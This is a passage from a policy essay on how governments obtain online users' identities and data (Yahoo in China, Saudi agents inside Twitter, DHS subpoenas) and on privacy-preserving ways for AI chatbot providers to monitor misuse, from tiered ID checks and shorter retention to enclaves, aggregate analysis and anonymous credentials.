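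Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, said the company had to obey local law and didn't know what the police wanted the information for. Yahoo's general counsel told Congress much the same under oath in 2006. But in 2007 a human rights group published the bureau's request, which cited a case of suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". Lantos (2007), who chaired the House committee, said anybody working in China would have recognised this as the usual charge against dissidents. His staff found that Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing had had the document all along. Yahoo had no procedure for its headquarters to review such demands.

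The police could not have obtained records that Yahoo had never kept. Supporters of record-keeping can reply that Yahoo needed better lawyers, and OpenAI's present policy requires staff to consider human rights norms before they answer a foreign government. Such a review would have helped if someone in California had read the request and refused it. But a company with staff in Beijing has to consider what may happen to them if it refuses, and Yang also said that he would not put his employees at risk.

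Yahoo settled with the families of Shi and another prisoner, Wang Xiaoning, in 2007, and later created a $17.3 million fund to help people imprisoned for speaking freely online. The non-profit that managed the fund spent less than $650,000 on direct support for the dissidents, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents*.

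### Saudi Arabia's contacts inside Twitter

A government that expects a company to refuse a request for user information can approach one of its employees instead. In 2014, an anonymous Twitter account, @mujtahidd, was posting about alleged corruption in the Saudi royal family. That December, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relationships with influential users in the Middle East, met Bader Binasaker in London. Binasaker was a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024) describes what followed.

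Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000, and the two men talked about @mujtahidd. Over the next few months, Abouammo repeatedly opened the account's records with Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. He sent two more payments of the same size after Abouammo left the company.

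By then Binasaker had met a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, who also repeatedly looked up @mujtahidd. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah about it, he fled with his family to Saudi Arabia, where he got a job at bin Salman's charitable foundation.

At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia who had mocked the government on Twitter. She said that his jailers kept him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared. The court's summary of the facts doesn't connect him to the Twitter accounts that Abouammo accessed. Investigators didn't recover the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, so the evidence that Abouammo passed on what he saw was circumstantial, though the trial judge thought there was a lot of it.

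In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, and he was released in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for faking an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors should have tried that charge in Seattle, where he made the document. The ruling did not affect the other counts, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

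Abouammo's job was to help celebrities, yet he could look up the phone number of an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family. Tighter internal controls would have made that harder and might have exposed him sooner. Such controls can't remove the risk of insider abuse entirely, because a company that verifies users and reviews flagged chats has to let some employees see who users are and what they wrote.

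### Subpoenas about critics of American immigration policy

In the United States, an agency can demand the name behind an online account without asking a judge. Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a British journalist and doctoral student at Cornell University, briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest in 2024. In March 2025, under a new administration, the State Department began trying to revoke the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity. On 1 April, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Google an administrative subpoena for the name, address, IP address and other identifiers linked to his Gmail account.

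*Request to Investigate Google's Promise to Notify Users Before Turning Over Data* (Trujillo, 2026), by Thomas-Johnson's lawyer at EFF, describes what Google did next. Google had long promised to email users before giving their data to a government agency. ICE asked Google not to tell him about the request, but no court had ordered it to stay silent. For more than a month, Google neither handed over the data nor warned him. On 8 May it sent the data to ICE and told him the same day, in an email from an address that doesn't accept replies.

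Google's lawyers later explained that when a response is overdue, the company sometimes discloses the data and notifies the user at the same time to avoid further delay. Trujillo calculates that if Google did this in only 1 per cent of cases, more than 500 users a year would lose their chance to object. He has asked New York's attorney general to investigate. Android Authority's *Google defends its handling of user data after ICE subpoena* (2026) reports Google's response that it does tell users about subpoenas, but Thomas-Johnson's complaint is that it told him too late.

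He had left the country in April, so the disclosure came too late for ICE to arrest him there, but he lost a good chance of stopping it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, withdrew two subpoenas about Momodou Taal, another international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. Kaye argued in 2015 that a right to challenge a disclosure means little if nobody tells the person about the disclosure.

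By February 2026, DHS had also sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas over a few months, asking for the names behind accounts that criticised ICE or reported where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

One target was a retired man in the Philadelphia area. He had read about an Afghan asylum seeker and emailed a government lawyer, urging the agency to "apply principles of common sense and decency". DHS subpoenaed Google for his details. *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026) reports that, about two weeks after he learned of the subpoena, two DHS agents and a local police officer questioned him at his home. He went to court with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and DHS withdrew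 the subpoena within days.

EFF keeps a list of these demands, which it believes is far from complete. The table gives some of the others.

| Whose details DHS wanted | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six accounts that documented immigration enforcement in Southern California | Meta | DHS withdrew the subpoena after a court challenge |
| MontCo Community Watch, a Pennsylvania account that did the same | Meta | DHS withdrew both subpoenas after a court challenge |
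| Eleven accounts critical of ICE | Reddit | DHS withdrew three subpoenas after Reddit objected |
| A user who posted publicly available address information about an ICE officer | X | DHS withdrew the subpoena, but a grand jury subpoena replaced it |
| Voices of Racial Justice, a campaign group in Minnesota | PayPal and Venmo | The company disclosed data after 13 days |
| Ten YouTube accounts that reported on a protest at a Minnesota church, including the journalist Georgia Fort's | Google | Google objected after four days |
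| Georgia Fort and others | T-Mobile | T-Mobile disclosed data the same day |

Fort's case shows how little one careful company can do to protect a user when another hands over her data. Google objected to the demand for her details on 7 April 2026. Five days later, DHS asked T-Mobile for data about her, and T-Mobile provided it the same day.

DHS says it is protecting its officers. In a statement quoted in *Lawsuit* (2026), a Military.com report on EFF's attempt to obtain the agency's records, DHS said one subpoena was part of an investigation into threats and doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to expose them to harassment. It also claimed that death threats against officers had risen by 8,000 per cent. This explanation is more believable for some targets than for others. An officer whose address is circulating online has reason to want the police to find out who posted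 it, but the retired man's email threatened no one.

The companies had more freedom to refuse than many users realise. EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026) explains that a company can decline an administrative subpoena, and the agency must then drop it or persuade a judge to enforce it. Meta pushed back in private over one demand, but according to Trujillo (2026) it still told users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did so with the ACLU's help, but someone who couldn't find a free lawyer in that time would have lost.

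DHS withdrew the challenged subpoenas before any judge ruled on them. EFF takes this as proof that the agency knows the subpoenas are unlawful. The agency may also have wanted to avoid a ruling that would bind it later, and it had other ways to get the names. The Justice Department has since used criminal investigations to demand the names, addresses and banking information of at least two anonymous critics on Reddit and X. A user whose challenge leads the agency to withdraw a subpoena may therefore face a stronger demand later.

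### Real names in China

The American agencies had to ask for each name. A government can avoid this by making companies collect names in advance, and Kaye found such rules in many countries. Russia required popular bloggers to register with the media regulator, Iran required customers of internet cafés to give their real names, and nearly fifty African countries required SIM card registration or were about to.

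China has extended real-name registration to generative AI. Its regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' identities, for instance through a mobile number or national ID number, and may not let unverified users publish through the service. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that would have required every user of a generative AI service to supply a real identity. The final version, in force since August 2023, omitted that requirement. But it does require providers to act against anyone they find using their service for illegal activity, keep the records and report to the authorities.

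In practice, a phone number is the main way to identify a user. Chinese carriers must check a customer's identity before they activate a SIM card, and since December 2019 they have also had to scan the customer's face. A chatbot company that has a user's number may not know her name, but the police can get it from the carrier.

Suppose a student in Chengdu asks Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, what happened in Beijing in June 1989. Doubao refuses to answer questions about the massacre, according to the Human Rights Foundation. The company may still keep her question in its logs, along with a number that can be traced to her. China's 2023 rules forbid companies to unlawfully retain or share identifiable prompts. This may protect her from advertisers, but it offers little protection from the state, because the state writes the law.

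She also can't easily choose a more private chatbot. The foundation reports that the Cyberspace Administration had Maple AI, an encrypted chatbot, removed from Apple's Chinese app store because of the app's potential effect on public opinion and "capacity for social mobilization".

Anthropic's checks are very different from this. No law requires them, most users never face one, and police have to go through an American court to get the chats. Opponents of ID checks still worry that the systems are similar. A company that has collected passports for its own reasons has already done the slow part of the work for a government that later wants a real-name rule.

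### Whether people hold back

Governments have identified some people, but many more might never ask a question because they fear being identified, and that harm would not appear in court records. Kaye wrote that fear of exposure "likely deters" people from looking things up, but he gave no measurement.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could read. This gave researchers a chance to measure how awareness of surveillance affects what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered terrorism-related subjects taken from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the revelations,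 then fell to about 2.2 million within two months and stayed below their earlier peak.

The fall in readership is large, but it may be measured from an unusually high peak. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing two months before Snowden's revelations probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. Some of them would have stopped reading by the summer anyway.

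In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries before and after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance. People rated how likely each term was to get a user into trouble or embarrass them in front of someone they knew. After the revelations, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

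These studies make it likely that some people read less about sensitive subjects when they learn that a government may be watching. They don't measure the effect of an ID check, since Wikipedia's readers didn't have to identify themselves, and they predate modern chatbots by almost a decade. Chatbot users don't seem very frightened at the moment, since hundreds of millions of them confide in chatbots about their debts, symptoms and fears. They may have weighed the risk and accepted it, but many probably assume that the conversation is private. If so, one well-publicised prosecution could change their behaviour quickly.

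Averages can also miss the people who matter most to this argument. ChatGPT's traffic would barely change if every dissident in a country stopped using it. The Human Rights Foundation already advises activists to assume that a public chatbot's operator can collect what they type and link it to them. It says the only truly secure approaches are to leave out sensitive information or use privacy-protecting tools. An activist who leaves out sensitive information is following informed advice, but she can't ask for help with the problems that worry her most.

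### From email to chatbots

None of the surveillance cases above involved a chatbot. Shi Tao, @mujtahidd and the critics of ICE had all sent something to other people, and a government saw it and wanted to know who had sent it. A prompt normally goes only to the provider, so the police need some other reason to suspect the user before they would think to ask for her chats.

Investigators may occasionally know a prompt before they know whose account it came from, as agents investigating child-abuse websites did when they served a 2025 warrant on OpenAI. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) considers that warrant properly narrow. It sought the one account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, so it was very unlikely to expose anyone else. A demand for everyone who had searched for a street address would be far worse, because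 it could identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver along with an arsonist. The center expects more demands of this kind for chatbot records.

DHS's administrative subpoenas also could obtain only account details, not content. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that content includes a chatbot's replies as well as the user's prompts, which would protect whole conversations from such a subpoena. The recent American cases are therefore good evidence that an agency will try to identify a chatbot user it dislikes, but much weaker evidence that it could read her conversations without a judge's approval.

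Police may not need the provider to obtain a user's chats. *The Washington Post* reviewed court cases involving chatbot transcripts and found that police had often taken them from the users' own devices, the Daily Herald reports. In Missouri, for example, police had no warrant for one man's phone, but he consented to a search. Being anonymous to OpenAI would not have helped him, because the chats were on his phone.

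For now, the danger from AI providers' chat logs is an inference from what governments did with email and social media. EFF's list of DHS subpoenas contains no demand to an AI company for chatbot records. The Human Rights Foundation answers "yes" when asked whether prompts could be used against dissidents, but its newsletter doesn't name anyone to whom this has happened. A case of a government punishing a dissident or journalist over chats that an AI company had handed over would be much stronger evidence than any of these parallels.

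Supporters of anonymous use cannot name a dissident whom the secret police found through her AI chats, but they can reasonably infer that such cases exist and have not become public. The request that exposed Yahoo became public three years after the police sent it, and the American subpoenas usually come to light only when a company warns the user and she goes to court. A secret police force would have no reason to announce how it found a dissident. But the lack of known cases could also mean that they are rare, and the argument for anonymous use would be stronger with a named example.

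The older cases also complicate the argument against ID checks in particular, because Yahoo, Twitter and Google did not need passports to expose these users. An IP address led the Chinese police to Shi Tao's office, and Abouammo could look up an email address and a phone number. As Kaye warned, a false name offers little protection if the company still holds such data. Supporters of verification could say that asking for a passport adds little risk, since a determined government can usually find the user anyway.

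Reddit doesn't require a name or even an email address. A user who provides neither and hides her IP address leaves the Department of Homeland Security very little to subpoena. If a chatbot company requires her passport, it will know who she is even if she takes the same precautions.

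## The case for narrow checks and unnamed records

People who hold the middle position want chatbot companies to ask for passports only rarely. They accept that a provider should know who is using its model to look for flaws in bank software or to redesign a virus, but they don't think it needs to know who is asking about divorce.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes customer checks that would apply only to AI systems with harmful capabilities in fields such as hacking and synthetic biology. It worries about attaching verified names to what people tell a chatbot they treat as a therapist, but it doubts that those conversations need a very dangerous model, "as long as you're not discussing manufacturing nuclear weapons in your therapy sessions". If that is right, a company can limit its checks to people who want the dangerous capabilities.

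Supporters of the middle position want the provider to keep monitoring everyone for misuse, but without leaving a readable record with a name on it. Some techniques for this are already used on a large scale, others are mostly proposals, and all of them leak some information.

### Identity checks for dangerous capabilities

Cybersecurity requests are hard for a chatbot to handle because people who defend a network do many of the same things as people who attack it. A model that refuses to analyse malware can't help a hospital technician who has just found some on a server. OpenAI's Daybreak program, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, addresses this by giving approved users fewer refusals.

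Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking that a patch works. Red covers research into new vulnerabilities and authorised tests of an organisation's security, and it gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue, since OpenAI reserves Red for approved businesses, with a few exceptions.

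An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan and must protect the account with a physical security key, a small device that a thief with a stolen password wouldn't have. She must also prove her identity, which involves a government ID and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also asks about the applicant's professional work, and says that the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

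Someone who doesn't want to show her ID can still use ordinary ChatGPT. Most dissidents will never need Daybreak, but the people who protect them might. A volunteer who examines an exile's phone for spyware is analysing malware, and he may live in a country where Daybreak isn't available. If he fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or tell him what the check found. OpenAI also removed some people's Blue access after finding a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again.

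Approval doesn't reduce what OpenAI records, either. A Daybreak user doesn't get zero data retention by default, so OpenAI may hold both proof of his identity and his prompts about security flaws. Anthropic also restricts its strongest cyber and biology capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security specialists and life scientists can use that model, while anyone can use its sibling, Claude Fable 5.2.

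Biologists have developed the idea of tiers in more detail because they already use specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict how they behave. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts these tools into four risk levels. The check depends on the tool's level and on whether the user downloads it or runs it on the developer's servers.

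| Risk level and example | To use it on the developer's servers | To download it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| 2: a general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | No check | Working email address or phone number; link to a relevant institution or group |
| 3: designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Same as downloading a level 2 tool | Also a firmer identity check and evidence of belonging to the scientific community |
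| 4: trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data | Same as downloading a level 3 tool | Also documents for a specific project that needs the tool |

Carter and Butchello would accept a phone or video call instead of a passport, even for the firmer identity check. They allow easier access through the developer's servers because the developer can watch for odd requests and cut a user off. They warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For this reason, one person they interviewed wanted a human to judge applications. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans increasingly strict checks for the riskier tools on its platform.

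*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes leaving most of the vetting to research institutions. A biologist would apply through her university, which would confirm her identity and vouch for her project. The company hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust, screen the designs its users generated, and look for work that didn't match the stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who generated proteins resembling influenza would pass a review, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria and generated the same proteins would face harder questions.

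Feldman and colleagues argue that few people outside research institutions need a tool that could help design a pandemic, whereas all sorts of people have good reasons to use general chatbots. Their scheme could spare a biologist from giving her passport to another company, because her university already knows who she is. But they want to be able to trace misuse to a person, so the records would still lead to her name. They also want companies to share lists of banned users, so one company's mistake could shut a researcher out of the whole field.

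The scheme would also exclude anyone on certain US government lists, including those for sanctions and foreign terrorist organisations. Feldman and colleagues prefer such lists to subjective judgments about who is trustworthy. A list is easier to apply, but the government still decides who goes on it, and many governments call their opponents terrorists.

### The government's list of approved customers

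The US government can quickly become involved in choosing an AI company's customers, as it did in June 2026. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this limit and the company had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI didn't publish the partners' names, but The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put their number at 20.

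*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more bluntly in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Park, 2026, *The Federal Gate*). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The government cleared a general release on 8 July, twelve days after the announcement.

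Critics complained that the government had published no criteria and offered no appeal. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which the administration approves the Republican National Committee for a new model before an election, refuses the Democratic National Committee, and tells nobody. The think tank doesn't identify a critic whom the administration kept out, but a critic excluded under a secret list might never find out why. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

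Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 announcement, the Commerce Department did exclude foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by imposing export controls. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to block all foreign nationals and, as a result, cut off everyone at short notice. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which users were American. A company that had already checked every passport could have kept its American customers, so rules based on nationality give providers a reason to adopt the broad verification that the middle position is meant to avoid.

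On 26 June the US government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, but only for selected American organisations, so a newsroom run by exiles in Berlin could not have gained access. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number of selected organisations at more than 100.

These episodes count against some forms of tiered access more than others. Daybreak restricts certain kinds of security work, and someone refused access can still use ChatGPT to write a leaflet or translate a court summons. The June preview withheld a whole general-purpose model. When an access list controls fewer capabilities, a government can take less from its critics by keeping them off it. It would also help to publish the criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow an appeal to someone independent. Daybreak falls short on giving reasons and on independent appeals.

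### Shorter retention

The great majority of users would never face an identity check, and for them the risk comes from stored logs. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to delete the logs sooner. If a woman sends a chatbot ten messages a day and the provider deletes each one after 30 days, a demand for her records would yield 300 messages. If the provider keeps them for two years, as Anthropic may with flagged chats, the same demand would yield 7,300. Under Google's 72-hour limit for temporary chats, it would yield 30.

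Early deletion helps most when the danger arises later, for example when a new government takes an interest in old conversations. It helps much less when an agency already suspects a user, because the agency can have the remaining messages preserved or make a new demand every month. Deleting old messages does not make those still in the log any harder to read, and the user's name and payment details may be kept longer than any of the messages.

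A 30-day log would be long enough to catch the man who spread his questions about hospital computers over three weeks, but not if he had taken three months. Deleting records after 30 days lowers storage costs, but users lose old conversations they wanted to keep unless the app saves them on their devices.

Business customers already have limits of this kind. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its programming interface for developers for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable and Mythos, after which the company deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Anthropic had previously kept nothing for some businesses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected the change to be unpopular but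 considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

### Classify and discard

A provider can also check each exchange as it happens and then delete it immediately. A classifier reads the prompt and the answer, blocks anything dangerous, and passes on at most a short verdict, such as "possible malware". OpenAI's zero data retention for approved business customers works roughly like this.

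The deletion has exceptions. If a classifier detects what may be an image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep a particular customer's flagged content, after written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. The promise does not cover account and billing information.

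The verdicts can be sensitive too. A record that an account triggered a filter for violent extremism on 3 May contains none of the user's words, but a hostile police force could still use it against the user. A journalist who had only asked about a bombing in the news couldn't prove that from the provider's records, because the provider would have deleted the conversation. A provider that deletes conversations should therefore delete its verdicts quickly as well.

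Misuse that someone spreads over several conversations, like the questions about hospital computers, will often go undetected. The provider also can't look for earlier cases when it discovers a new kind of attack.

Narrow checks require little extra computing, since providers already run classifiers. The larger drawback is that nobody can investigate a mistake without logs. This is one reason ordinary ChatGPT users, whose accounts OpenAI can suspend, might not want every log deleted immediately.

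### Logs that the provider cannot read

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to detect patterns across conversations without letting their staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps the customer's prompts either on the customer's own servers or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software examines related conversations together. If it finds a dangerous pattern, OpenAI learns the category and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

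Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a similar plan, which the company designed with more than a hundred customers, including large banks. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of logs in the customer's own cloud account and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use zero data retention until it was ready.

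Under this arrangement, a government that served a warrant on the provider would get less. It would have to go to the customer, who would then know about the demand and could fight it. A thief inside OpenAI would find text he couldn't decrypt.

However, the customer is usually an employer. If an official uses her ministry's account to ask how to contact a reporter safely, the ministry holds the log and its security staff receive any warning. The system works best when the customer wants to catch the misuse, as a bank does when somebody steals an employee's login. If the customer is a criminal, warning him doesn't help anyone else, though OpenAI would still see the warning's category and could close the account.

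Neither system covers ordinary consumer accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro users keep their existing settings. So a bank can stop OpenAI's reviewers from reading its prompts, but a refugee with a free ChatGPT account can't.

Confidential computing could give individuals something similar. An ordinary server decrypts a prompt before the model reads it, and an administrator could copy the text at that point. Some chips can set aside a secure enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Before the user's app sends anything, it requests from the chip a signed statement of what software is running in the enclave, a step called remote attestation. If that software matches a version that outsiders have inspected, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The model answers inside the enclave, which then erases the conversation.

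A provider could run a misuse classifier in the same enclave and block a dangerous answer without a person reading it. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because a provider will want to change its classifier often, and someone trustworthy must check that each new version doesn't also copy the prompts out of the enclave.

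An enclave doesn't hide the user's IP address, the time of her message or how she paid. She must also trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips. The classifier may miss an unfamiliar kind of misuse that a human reviewer would have recognised, and the police will have no transcript afterwards.

*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (Human Rights Foundation, 2025) recommends Maple AI, which runs open models (those whose files anyone can download) inside enclaves. The foundation noted that such chatbots worked only with open models, so their users gave up the leading closed ones. Apple has used a related design since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle.

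### Counting conversations with Clio

Some monitoring doesn't require a provider to look at individuals. If scammers start using Claude to write fake job offers, Anthropic can use its analysis tool, Clio, to learn of the trend without knowing who they are. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions together, and a model summarises each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or users; *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Another model then grades each summary from 1, if it contains something like a name or location, to 5, if it contains only general details.

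An analyst might end up with a record that several hundred conversations involved job adverts for companies that don't exist. Anthropic could use this to train a classifier to detect the scam. To ban the scammers, though, its staff would have to trace those conversations back to particular accounts, and the records would then be about identifiable people again.

Clio drops conversations from groups below the minimum size, which protects both a person with an unusual problem and a lone poisoner. Clio can therefore show a provider what kinds of misuse are spreading, but the provider needs another system to catch the rare user who is planning a murder.

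Anthropic's paper on the tool, *Clio* (2024), describes two remaining privacy risks. Identifying details might get past several stages, especially if each stage misses the same kind of detail. A summary might also expose a group without naming anyone in it. If it showed that members of a banned church in one province were asking how to leave the country, the police there would know which group to investigate. Anthropic considers such failures unlikely and says it audits the system regularly.

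*CLIOPATRA* examines how to extract private information from these summaries. A minimum of 50 conversations hides a woman only if the other 49 come from other people. Someone who could guess roughly what she had asked might help her conversation meet the minimum by entering 49 similar ones.

Clio also has to process the original conversations, so the provider must hold them while it runs. If the provider then keeps the logs for months, authorities can obtain them with a warrant, however careful the summaries are. Aggregate analysis therefore protects users mainly when the provider also deletes the originals quickly.

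### Anonymous credentials

With all of these techniques, the provider may still know whose account it is. An anonymous credential would let a user prove only a specific fact, for example that she is an adult or that she has paid. Many of these credentials rely on a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. It works a little like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter without letting the signer read it.

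In a small example, an issuer checks people's documents and signs numbers for those who pass. It publishes two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 7, secret. All calculations are "mod 33", which means only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept.

1. The user picks a message, 5, which will become her token. She also picks a random blinding factor, 2.
2. She hides the message by multiplying it by the cube of the blinding factor: 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. She sends 7 to the issuer, along with her ID.
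3. The issuer checks her ID and signs what she sent by raising it to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28, and it returns 28.
4. She removes the blinding by dividing by 2, which gives 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, although the issuer has never seen a 5.
5. She gives the chatbot company 5 and 14. The company cubes 14, gets 2,744, and finds that the remainder is 5. Only the issuer could have produced a signature that passes this test, so the company accepts the token.

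Suppose the police later obtain the records of both the issuer and the chatbot company. The issuer's file links her name to 7, and the company's file contains 5. Nothing connects the two, because other messages, such as 10 with a blinding factor of 16, could also have reached the issuer as 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone can work out the secret power from a number as small as 33.

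Privacy Pass, which became an internet standard in 2024, uses this kind of cryptography to issue tokens in batches. A chatbot company could sell a subscriber 300 tokens a month and collect one with each prompt. The company would know that a subscriber had paid for the prompt, but it couldn't tell which one from its payment records.

Such tokens make bans difficult. If a man uses one to write a blackmail letter, the company can refuse that token, but his next one looks like anybody else's. To keep him out, the company needs an identifier that stays the same each time he returns.

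A credential can provide this with a per-person tag. The issuer gives each person only one credential, which contains a secret number that the issuer never sees. Suppose the man's secret is 6, and one chatbot company publishes the number 2 while another publishes 3. His tag at each company is the remainder when that company's number, raised to the power of his secret, is divided by 23. This gives 18 at the first company (2⁶ = 64) and 16 at the second (3⁶ = 729). He also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the company his tag comes from a properly signed credential but reveals nothing else.

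If the first company catches him blackmailing someone, it bans tag 18. If he comes back with a new email address and phone, his credential will produce 18 again, so the company can enforce the ban without learning his name. The second company knows him only as 16 and can't tell that he is the same man. As with the signature, real systems use much larger numbers so that nobody can work out the secret from the tag.

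In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and many colleagues proposed personhood credentials along these lines. Each would show that its holder is a real person, and an issuer would give each applicant only one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at every service. A government office might check her passport once, but it wouldn't learn which chatbots she used afterwards.

The tag still links all of a user's conversations at one company, so if she types her address in one, she has identified herself in the rest. If she collects a token at 9.00 and spends it at 9.01, the timing may also identify her. The issuer has a list of everyone who asked for a credential, and in some countries asking for one could itself look suspicious. A government that issues credentials can also refuse them to people it dislikes.

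A banned blackmailer could rent a credential from somebody who needs the money. He would also have less to fear from the police, who would get a tag instead of a name and have to identify him some other way. A mistaken ban would do more harm to an innocent user, because she couldn't start again with a new account. The company could make tags expire each year, which would limit that harm and split her history into separate years, but the blackmailer's ban would expire too.

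The calculations take very little computing power. It is harder to find an issuer that people trust to check documents, replace lost credentials and refuse replacements to people who falsely claim to have lost theirs. Apple devices already use Privacy Pass tokens to show websites that a visitor is probably not a bot. Chatbot companies instead ask for identity documents. OpenAI could accept a credential that proves a person is an approved security researcher, but it requires a government ID for Daybreak. Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept digital IDs.

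### Proxies and models that run at home

A user who doesn't want to wait for the companies can put a proxy between herself and the chatbot. The Human Rights Foundation lists OpenRouter, PayPerQ and Routstr, which forward prompts from many customers, so that the provider sees the proxy's account instead of hers. She can still use leading closed models, and she can pay PayPerQ and Routstr in Bitcoin. But the proxy receives her IP address unless she hides it, and investigators can sometimes trace Bitcoin payments through the public ledger. The provider also still receives her prompts, so if she pastes in an email from her source, it gets the source's name even if she has hidden her own.

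She can keep her prompts from every company only by running a model on her own computer. She can download an open model, run it with a free program such as Ollama or LM Studio, and disconnect from the internet. The foundation considers this the most private option. No provider has a log to lose or hand over, and the website that supplied the model can record at most that someone at her IP address downloaded it.

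She needs a laptop powerful enough to run a model, and it can run only the smaller ones, which are less capable than those on a provider's servers. Her conversations may also remain on the laptop, where police or a husband who knows her password can read them. Disk encryption would help against the police in some countries, but it won't stop someone who can force her to unlock the machine.

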